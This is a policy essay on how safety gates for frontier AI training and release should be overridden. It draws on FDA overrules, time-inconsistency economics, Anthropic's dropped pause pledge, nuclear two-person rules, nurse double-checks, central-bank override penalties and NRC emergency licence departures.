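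That argument is troubling for anyone who wants companies to keep their own gates, because a company can't restrict or stop its models unless it can influence them. The dispute was about military use of a model, not whether Anthropic could train or release one, so it is only indirect evidence about gates. But within four months the administration had penalised Anthropic for insisting on limits and then forced its newest models offline because their limits seemed too weak.

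The government's aims were also broader than safety. When Commerce lifted the June order, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). A model could serve US interests as an administration sees them and still be dangerous.

This is a strong argument against giving the government every kind of override, but a much weaker one against giving it the power to stop training or deployment. Congress could let a regulator block a model while expressly denying the executive branch any power to compel a release or the removal of safeguards. The government could still abuse its power to stop, for instance by threatening one company's launch to win concessions on something else. Requiring a court to confirm each order would help prevent such abuse.

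### Who decides inside the agency

A regulator with the final say still has to decide who within the agency holds it. At the FDA, which has approved products before sale for decades, leaders have sometimes overruled the scientists who examined the evidence.

In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The main trial had 12 patients. The agency's reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak for approval, and a panel of outside advisers narrowly agreed. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, approved it anyway, arguing that a very small increase in a muscle protein was reasonably likely to help patients. Ellis Unger, a senior official on the review, formally appealed, but the FDA commissioner deferred to Woodcock.

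According to FDA records of the dispute, Woodcock was concerned that the manufacturer, Sarepta, might not have enough money to continue its research without an approval. She may well have been thinking of future patients. But a regulator is supposed to keep this kind of commercial consideration out of the decision, and it got in without any bribe or conflict of interest.

In 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled reviewers on Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for the same disease. Elevidys, a gene therapy, had missed the main goal of a large trial, and the FDA had previously approved it only for children aged four and five who could walk. Marks extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. In 2025 two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment, and the FDA later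 restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk.

The deaths show how much can depend on one official's override, though they don't fully vindicate the reviewers, who mainly doubted that the therapy worked. The aftermath is also relevant to the European Commission's power to request a recall. When the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments in July 2025, the company at first refused, then agreed a few days later.

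A regulator's political superiors can overrule it too. In 2011 the FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to let girls of any age buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered her to refuse. In this case the politician wanted more restriction than the scientists did. A federal judge ruled in April 2013 that Sebelius's order was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and the FDA dropped the age limit that June, a year and a half after the order.

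The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power directly to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss. A president who wanted a model on the market could probably prevent the Secretary from blocking it, whatever the department's experts advised. Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness, because the court could act only if Commerce asked it to.

People know who overruled whom at the FDA because the agency published its reviewers' objections to both Sarepta treatments, and Hamburg publicly disagreed with Sebelius. The public has no comparable record for Astra's launch. Congress could require Commerce to publish its experts' recommendation, with any secrets removed, whenever the Secretary overrules them.

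## The case for gates that nobody can override

Anyone who can waive a gate, whether an executive, director, engineer or regulator, may one day do so under pressure. The obvious solution is to give nobody that power. Economists have a subtler argument for the same conclusion, which applies even when the person in charge is wise and unselfish.

### When the best plan stops being best

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan today can stop being the best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nobody's goals have changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

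Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there. But once houses are there, the government will want to protect them with dams and levees, because the only alternative is to let them flood. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that living on the plain is worth $10 million to the families who would move there, that floods would do $50 million of damage, and that dams would cost taxpayers $30 million. If nobody builds, society neither gains nor loses. Houses with dams leave it $20 million worse off, and houses without dams leave it $40 million worse off. So the government announces that it will never build dams, which is the right policy if people believe it. Once the houses are up, though, dams would cut the loss from $40 million to $20 million, so a humane government breaks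 its word and builds them. The families expect this, so they build their houses. If the government were unable to build dams, they would stay away, and society would avoid the $20 million loss.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and that changing the rules should be slow and difficult except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years.

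Thomas Schelling, another economist, had already shown that people can gain by giving up options. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying more would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept his price. This works only if the seller can see the bet and the buyer can't cancel it. But Schelling noticed that the seller can ask the third party to call off the bet. Such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to someone else, who is hopefully harder to reach or has less reason to give way.

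The philosopher Jon Elster studied people who bind themselves against their own future weakness. His best-known example, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), is Ulysses, who wanted to hear a song that lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. The plan depended on the crew as much as the rope. They had wax in their ears, so the song didn't tempt them, and they untied him once the ship had passed the island.

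Elster later became more doubtful about applying this idea to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quotes a historian's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. The warning also applies to company policies, because the leaders who write a gate mostly bind junior staff and their own successors, and can usually rewrite the gate if it starts to bind them.

### Planning for the waiver

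A gate that the CEO can waive has the same problem as the flood plain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team can build good safeguards for $20 million if it starts early. Otherwise, the company will have to choose at launch between a delay that costs $300 million and a waiver that exposes the public to $100 million of expected harm. A CEO who weighs both fairly will grant the waiver. The team can predict this months in advance, so it may well spend the $20 million making the model more capable instead. Meanwhile, customers sign contracts based on the planned launch date, which makes a delay even more expensive.

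If nobody can grant a waiver, the team knows that missing the requirement will cost $300 million, so it builds the safeguards early. The company spends $20 million, and the public avoids the $100 million of expected harm.

The same figures count against a fixed gate if nobody can build the safeguards in time, because the company loses $300 million to prevent $100 million of harm. So forbidding waivers works best when a team that tries hard can meet the requirement. If the expected harm were $10 billion, a fair-minded CEO would refuse the waiver anyway, and the ban would be useful mainly because real CEOs are under pressure to underestimate the harm.

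A rule without waivers should be easier to keep if it applies before training rather than at release. Kydland and Prescott pointed out that a law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem without any promise about dams. A gate at the start of a large training run is like that law, because the company hasn't yet spent the money. A gate at release is more like a promise not to build dams, since the model is finished and customers are waiting for it. An early gate has to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities and on tests of the safeguards, though, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

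### Anthropic's pause pledge

The most important attempt to bind an AI company in this way was the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The policy had an escape clause for emergencies and Anthropic could revise it, but many people understood the pledge to be binding. GovAI notes that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

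The pledge did some of what the theory predicts. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes that it made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than they would otherwise have been. Karnofsky led Anthropic's work on version 3.0 of the policy, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the old version's benefits. Protecting against jailbreaks took work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made it clear to all of them that the company's leaders had publicly promised this protection. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

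The policy worked badly at the next level. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models almost as severely. The urgency that had accompanied ASL-3 disappeared. The remaining choices seemed to be trying long shots that would probably waste resources, or making gradual improvements and hoping the deadline wouldn't arrive soon.

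Karnofsky also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account shows a serious drawback of forbidding waivers, because people who can't ask for one have a strong reason to argue about the test result instead.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

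Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic's main argument was that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because other developers carry on while it loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered keeping the pledge and defining the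 higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for that, since outsiders would have found a loosely defined gate harder to criticise than an open retreat.

Karnofsky goes further and says that unilateral pause commitments were never a good idea. He expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe and can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic paused during that period, it would look alarmist and its rivals could raise money and hire people more easily. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but has very little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance.

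This argument is strong against promising to pause for years but much weaker against promising to pause for weeks, as Anthropic showed this November when it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but he evidently thought Anthropic could tolerate the delay.

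Anthropic could therefore have replaced its open-ended pledge with a limited one, such as a mandatory pause of up to two months whenever a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. This would still have given teams a reason to prepare early, and it would have been much less likely to let a careless rival take the lead. Version 3.0 contains no such pledge. The steps announced in November are not a substitute, because Amodei described them as experiments and not permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

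In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He may well mean it, but the promise depends entirely on the beliefs of people who would lose a great deal by changing their minds, which is the problem precommitment is supposed to solve.

### What the critics say

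GovAI worries that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have damaged the company's reputation, and keeping it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Admitting to high risk in a published report while defending a launch won't have the same effect. Still, GovAI was less troubled than many critics because it already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

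*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November just before Anthropic listed its shares, is much harsher. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit and one of the signatories, added in its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that Anthropic's attempt to build self-improving AI was reckless.

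Anthropic announced the February change publicly and Karnofsky defended it at great length, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The criticism of Anthropic's branding is stronger, because the company benefited for more than two years from a pledge that sounded firmer than it was. Karnofsky himself writes that the company was responsible for that impression. Someone who took a job there in 2024 partly because of the pledge has a reasonable complaint.

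The unusual mix of signatories includes Nobel laureates and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the entrepreneur known as Beff Jezos, who promotes a movement to accelerate AI. People who disagree this much about how fast AI should advance can agree that a company's conduct doesn't match its image, but they would find it much harder to agree on what it should promise instead. The statement doesn't ask Anthropic to restore the pledge.

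Other critics think the newer promises are too small. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the company's 14-day wait is so inadequate it nearly left him speechless.

### Did precommitment fail?

Anthropic's experience proves little about precommitment, because a promise that its maker can amend is not a precommitment.

But the pledge had more force than a statement of intent. Karnofsky began pushing to replace it in February 2025, and it took him a year. He rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked. The pressure he felt over risk assessments is further evidence, since nobody would have worried about crossing a threshold that had no consequences. The pledge seems to have distorted judgments about the models without being firm enough to last until Anthropic had to keep it.

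The pledge could plausibly have taken effect within nine months of its removal. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. Karnofsky believed that crossing the equivalent threshold under the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic has redefined the threshold since February and based its finding on the models it expects to build, not on those it already has.

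Karnofsky had expected something like this. He argued in February that the last possible moment to change the pledge could come fairly soon, and that abandoning it then would send a worse message than revising it early. He is probably right about the message, but a commitment that a company removes because it may soon become hard to keep protects the public no more than one it breaks when it applies.

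The episode also supports Karnofsky's complaint about hard thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Zinner writes that METR calculated from the report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of roughly 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't yet crossed it. They may have been right, but if a factor of 2 had triggered an automatic pause, Anthropic would have had a great deal of money riding on a difference of 0.03. A gate without waivers therefore needs someone independent to take the measurements.

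So Anthropic's experience is good evidence that a company will drop a burdensome promise if it can, and decent evidence that a requirement it can't meet makes it want to. It offers very little evidence of how a company would behave if it couldn't drop the promise.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also promise to hold back only under certain conditions, which partly answers the worry about losing to careless rivals. Anthropic does this in Appendix A of its RSP. In version 3.4, the current one, Anthropic makes two promises that could require a delay, both about models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

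- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about theirs, it will delay its own until it matches their level of safety.

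Neither promise applies in the most worrying situation, when several companies are close together and one of them is cutting corners. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close, and a single careless competitor is enough to cancel its duty to match the others. Anthropic may then go ahead on its own judgment.

The promise to match rivals would help more if every developer adopted it, but only once they were all safe. No company could then let its standards slip without having to delay its next model. If none were safe to begin with, none would have to improve first, and all could continue as they were without breaking the promise. Karnofsky describes these promises as mainly a signal of intentions, with fairly small benefits and drawbacks.

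Under section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place unless it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI may then lower its requirements in that area of risk, within the limits already described, but it must share information showing that its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

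The difference in starting points matters because companies know little about each other's unreleased models. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it can't tell what a rival is doing, while Anthropic has no duty under Appendix A to delay in the same situation. GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy also started with strict safeguards and allowed the company to relax them, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and tightens them only in certain cases.

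OpenAI's approach is better on this point, since uncertainty about a rival shouldn't by itself be a reason to take more risk. Karnofsky objects that a company could end up in a very costly pause that nobody inside or outside it thinks is a good idea, just because it lacked evidence about its competitors. A time limit on the pause would mostly answer this objection.

### What could bind a company more firmly

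A company that wanted to tie its own hands has several ways to do it, though somebody could eventually undo each of them.

| Method | How it would work | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company promises an outside party that it will hold back models that fail the gate | The outside party, by releasing the company, or the company, by breaking the contract and paying damages |
| Charter | The company writes the gate into its certificate of incorporation | The board and shareholders, with whatever majority the charter requires |
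| Statute | The law forbids training or releasing models that fail the gate | The legislature, or officials who decline to enforce the law |
| Outside keys | An outside body holds a digital key that the company needs to start a large run or release a model | The keyholders, a government that can compel them, or anyone with an unprotected copy of the model |

A company that binds itself by contract needs a partner with little reason to release it, as Schelling's example suggests. That rules out most customers and investors. A state government is a better choice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California is the nearest existing example, because OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent. But the agreement protects the powers of a board committee and doesn't require OpenAI to stop any particular model.

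A charter is harder to change than a policy, but this may not help much if a few people control the votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so together they could easily meet an ordinary majority requirement. The charter could also require the consent of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Mowshowitz believes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Founders who believe this would be under great pressure to remove a gate that blocked such work.

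Of these methods, only a statute also binds a company's domestic rivals, so it removes much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. Parekh reports that Amodei now proposes a law that would let the government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training. Repealing a law takes far longer than planning a launch, but a law is easier to weaken before it takes effect. For example, New York's governor negotiated the removal of the RAISE Act's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

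Giving the keys to people outside the company comes closest to creating a gate that nobody can override. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret, which can divide a key among five people so that any three can use it but any two learn nothing about it. Controlling access to a computing cluster this way would probably work better than locking up a finished model, because a company has to run its model to test it and so will have usable copies. The keyholders could still agree to unlock a model that had failed its gate, but this override would be in the hands of people who gain nothing from the launch.

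All of these methods leave open what to do in cases the rule didn't foresee. Oliver Hart, one of the Nobel laureates who signed the November statement, won his prize partly for work on this problem. His theory starts from the fact that no contract can cover every contingency, so it matters who has the right to decide in the cases it leaves out. Karnofsky is right that nobody can write a perfect pause rule in advance. But that is a reason to choose the decision-maker carefully, and doesn't show that the company should keep the decision.

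The easiest improvement would be to slow down amendments. Anthropic's RSP lets a new version take effect on the day the company publishes it, and California's SB 53 lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it. Kydland and Prescott's proposal for a delay would work well here. A company could tighten a gate immediately, but any change that loosened it would take effect only after 90 days. Executives could still correct a bad rule, but they couldn't loosen a gate in time for next week's launch. A board that adopted this delay voluntarily could also abolish it, so it would be better to put it in SB 53, where only California's lawmakers or Congress could undo it.

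## The case for overrides that need two people or carry a cost

A company can allow waivers of a safety gate but require two people to agree to each one, or attach a consequence, such as a public explanation followed by an investigation. This is a middle option between a gate that the CEO can waive in private and one that nobody can waive. Waivers would remain available for the rare case that deserves one, but would be too much trouble for an ordinary launch.

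These requirements make sense for waivers and restarts but much less sense for stops, because waiting for a second signature delays an engineer who needs to halt a dangerous run.

### Nuclear weapons

Armed forces have long faced this problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when someone with proper authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. These aims conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer could also stop a loyal one who loses the code during an attack.

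The US military's two-person rule serves the "never" side. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch Minuteman missiles, two officers must together turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach. An immediate launch normally also needs a second crew in another launch centre to do the same.

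Troops holding a bomb with a coded lock can't detonate it until a higher authority sends them the code. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and saw American bombs on allied aircraft with a single American soldier guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons stationed with NATO forces.

The president alone can order a US nuclear attack. Advisers can object but cannot veto the order, and the officers who carry it out check only that it is genuine. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

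So the two-person rule protects against a rogue officer but not against a reckless president, and an AI company could easily end up with the same gap. If two engineers have to approve any copying of a model's weights, neither can steal the model alone, but both will presumably help to release it when the CEO tells them to. The usual defence of the president's sole authority, that enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour, doesn't apply to CEOs, because they never have to release a model that quickly.

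The locks may also have been weaker than they looked. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' codes set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress a decade later that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Outsiders can't settle the dispute. If Blair was right, the people responsible for making sure the missiles could always launch had disabled a protection that their political superiors believed was working. A company that relies on a lock should therefore have someone outside the launch team test it.

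### How much a second check adds

The best evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara reviewed 16 articles on the practice in 2012. In one of these, a clinical trial, having two nurses instead of one reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, about 29%. That is a useful improvement, but most errors remained.

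A later review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found 13 studies of double-checking, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) suggest a reason for these weak results. They watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses nearly always did one. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. The mandatory checks had no significant association with errors, and each took an average of 6.4 minutes.

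When nurses chose to double-check a dose without having to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. This fits the idea that a check is more useful when someone wants to know the answer, but it doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better, because the nurses who asked for them may have been more careful anyway.

How reliably a double-check works also depends on the kind of mistake. In a small randomised trial from 2018, Douglass and colleagues planted errors in a simulated emergency. All the nurses who double-checked noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who checked alone. Only 33% of the double-checkers noticed a wrong dose for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of the others. Deciding whether to release a model is much more like checking the dose than checking the vial, because two people can look at the same number and both miss what is wrong with it.

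Rank makes independence harder because it is difficult to tell your boss that he is about to make a serious mistake, even when your own safety is at stake. The US National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 major airline accidents to which the crew's actions contributed. In more than 80% of them, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring, although the two usually share the flying about equally. Captains may take the controls more often in difficult conditions, which would explain some of the difference. But the Board also found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's errors in 31 of the 37 accidents.

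A second signature on a waiver will add little if the first signatory can dismiss the second, or if the second has read only the first's summary. The second person should see the raw test results and write down a conclusion before learning what the first person thinks. That might take a few days, but a short delay is better than a signature that provides almost no check.

### Two approvals at AI companies

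AI companies already use something like the two-person rule to stop theft of model weights. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to require several people's authorisation for access to weights. Access would be temporary, and staff would need a justification, an employee's approval and a physical security device. The security team would review changes to the company's infrastructure. The plans weren't binding, but Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person, and that permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time.

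Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a published procedure for waivers, so the nearest comparison is how each decides to go ahead with a model. On paper, a researcher at OpenAI needs more approvals to access a model's weights than the CEO needs to release the model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left decisions on models that had reached its thresholds to a corporate governance body, but didn't specify how many people had to agree.

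Anthropic comes closest to a two-person rule, because its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together, and the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve some marginal-risk cases. But the RSO works for the CEO, and both rely on the same staff report. Anthropic could fix much of this by letting the trust appoint and dismiss the RSO. It should also specify that the model stays on hold if the CEO and RSO disagree.

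Sharing the decision also makes it easier to shift blame, but a company can reduce this by making each signatory write down their reasons separately. A board or court could then see which of them had overlooked a problem.

### Rules that someone can break at a price

A company could instead let one person grant the waiver but attach a cost to using it. In a 1992 paper on central banks, the economist Susanne Lohmann worked out how such an arrangement might work in practice.

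A government that controls monetary policy is tempted to boost output with surprise inflation. Workers foresee this and demand higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. One solution is to hand control to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. But this banker will do too little in a severe recession. In Lohmann's model, the government can therefore overrule the banker, but only by accepting a fixed penalty, such as political embarrassment.

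*Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited* (Lossani, Natale and Tirelli, 1996) gives a simple version of the mathematics. The government wants to minimise its loss, which is the square of the remaining shortfall in output plus τ times the square of inflation, where τ measures how much it dislikes inflation. The banker has the same formula with a higher τ. The government overrules the banker only if doing so would reduce its loss by more than the fixed cost, c.

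Suppose τ is 1 for the government and 3 for the banker, c is 2, and wages are already set. Each point of inflation reduces the output shortfall by one point.

| Shortfall without inflation | Inflation the banker prefers | Inflation the government prefers | Government's gain from imposing its choice over the banker's | Inflation the banker sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 |
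| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4 |

In the mild recession, the government would lose more than it gained by overruling the banker, so the banker can ignore it. In the deeper ones it would gain more than it lost, so the banker concedes just enough to make overruling pointless. The banker gives the government half of what it wants in the mildest case and four-fifths in the worst. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes this pattern as the central bank responding proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

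In Lohmann's model, as Lossani and colleagues note, the government never has to overrule the banker, because the banker gives way first. The model is often taken to mean instead that people will accept the penalty for breaking a rule only in large emergencies. Safety staff at an AI company may, like the banker, soften their findings in advance if they expect the CEO to accept a known penalty and overrule them. If a company has never granted a waiver, its gate may work perfectly, or its safety team may have learned when to give in. Outsiders need to see the original test results to tell the difference.

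Charging for waivers can still improve behaviour before a launch. In the earlier example, a fair-minded CEO would choose a waiver with $100 million of expected harm over a delay costing $300 million. If each waiver also cost the company $250 million, going ahead would cost $350 million, so the CEO would choose the delay. The team would foresee this and build the $20 million safeguards early. But if a delay would cost $2 billion because defenders needed the model during a wave of cyberattacks, the CEO would still use the waiver.

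A CEO who ignored harm to the public would pay $250 million to avoid a $300 million delay. The price also doesn't distinguish between a delay that costs $2 billion because people are in danger and one that costs as much because customers have signed contracts. A price therefore works better alongside a limit on the reasons for an override.

Most companies would lose reputation rather than money, and the size of that loss is hard to set. In a later article, Lohmann argued that the cost of overriding an institution depends on whether an audience punishes the override. Some breaches destroy an institution's credibility, while with others "nobody cares enough to make a fuss". A company loses almost no reputation from a waiver it never announces, and may lose little more from one buried in a 200-page system card.

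The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the British Treasury override the central bank and direct monetary policy if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. The Treasury must first consult the Bank's governor, and it must put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. The Treasury didn't use this power in the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic, which suggests that the conditions deter casual use, though it may also mean that the Bank did roughly what the government wanted.

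### Departing from a reactor's licence

Since 1983, operators of US nuclear power plants have been allowed to depart from their licence's technical specifications in an emergency. These specifications set operating limits and the steps operators must take if equipment fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) previously allowed no departures. When it proposed the change, the NRC (1982) explained that during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators needed to isolate tanks of emergency cooling water to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core, but the specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the situation.

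Section 50.54(x) of the federal regulations on reactors (eCFR) lets a plant take reasonable action that breaks its licence conditions in an emergency, if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and there is no obvious permitted action that would protect the public equally well. Section 50.54(y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator before anyone acts.

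A senior operator seems like a good choice. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, had argued for one because he understood that ordinary operators weren't trained or tested on the reasons for the specifications. Someone who knows why a rule exists is better placed to judge when breaking it will serve the same purpose. The NRC decided not to require its own staff to agree to the action, because it feared this would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, possibly to officials who weren't qualified to judge the action.

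A plant that departs from the rules must tell the NRC within an hour, according to the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. Under the eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, it then has 60 days to send a written report covering what happened, the causes, the consequences for safety and how it will prevent a repeat. When the NRC proposed the clause, it expected plants to use it rarely and promised to review each use carefully, but said it would punish a plant only if the action was unreasonable in the circumstances. This is sensible, since operators who expected a fine for every departure might follow the rules even when doing so would lead to a disaster.

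In 2008 the NRC considered whether this rule required a plant's emergency director to get a senior operator's agreement. An industry template required both to approve, which would have made it a two-person rule. But the NRC's draft guidance, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), allowed a more senior manager to decide alone, even without an operator's licence. Plants could still choose to require both approvals. Letting the manager decide alone makes the chain of command clear in an emergency, but it also lets someone without the technical training override someone who has it. An AI company should follow the industry template and require both approvals.

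The most useful feature of section 50.54(x) for AI is how narrowly it applies. It lets a plant's operator break the rules without permission to protect people from an immediate danger, but not just to avoid an expensive shutdown. Even when a shutdown would do nothing for safety, the plant needs the regulator's permission to avoid it. It must ask the NRC not to enforce the condition for a while, under a separate procedure described in the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*.

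AI companies could divide waivers the same way. An executive could be allowed to release a model that had failed its gate if waiting would clearly put more people in danger, as with an urgent repair to a model already on sale. If the company merely thinks the test is wrong, someone independent should decide, because the company has a financial interest in that conclusion. Very few launches would, or should, qualify for the emergency route.

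People can stretch even a narrow ground for an override. Section 50.54 also lets nuclear plants depart from their licences in a national security emergency, to carry out objectives set by the national command authority. An AI company in a race with China could describe almost any launch as a matter of national security. A nuclear plant can't declare the emergency itself, though, because the rule requires an act of Congress or a presidential order to establish one.

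The NRC repeats the public-safety clause in its newer rules for commercial reactors (eCFR, *Facility licensee requirements*), so it evidently still sees a need for the clause after more than 40 years.

### Breaking the glass

Computer systems often have a similar procedure called break-glass access, named after the glass panel over a fire alarm. US health privacy rules require hospitals to have a way to open electronic patient records in an emergency. Typically, a doctor who lacks permission to see a record can open it by entering a reason, and the system logs the access so that privacy staff can check it later.

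Break-the-glass access can go wrong if it is too easy to use. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg (2006) studied the logs of a Norwegian hospital records system and found that staff used exceptional access too often for it to be an exception. Many of the reasons they entered were uninformative or came from a standard list. The log grew too large to feasibly audit for misuse. The hospital had required a reason and kept a record, but this put almost no burden on anyone.

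Røstad and Edsberg also found that the informative reasons showed which staff lacked ordinary access they needed. An AI company could learn from its waivers in the same way. If several teams need a waiver for the same test, the test is probably faulty, and someone should fix it rather than keep approving exceptions.

Break-glass access can also be too hard to use. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The outage disabled many of the tools engineers would normally have used to fix it, and the company's strict physical security slowed the staff it sent in person. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), written by Google engineers, recommends limiting break-glass access to a small group, monitoring every use and testing the mechanism regularly. Testing is easy to neglect, but without it a rarely used mechanism may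 not work when people need it.

### What a good waiver needs

These procedures come from very different fields, but each gives particular people the power to override for a limited reason and leaves a record that someone else can examine. The last column of the table shows how an AI company could apply the same ideas.

| | Reactor licence | Bank of England | Break-glass access | AI waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
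| Who can use it | A senior operator or someone more senior | The Treasury | A small, authorised group | The CEO and someone the CEO can't dismiss |
| Permitted ground | Immediate danger to the public | Extreme economic circumstances | Urgent need for access | Waiting would put more people in danger |
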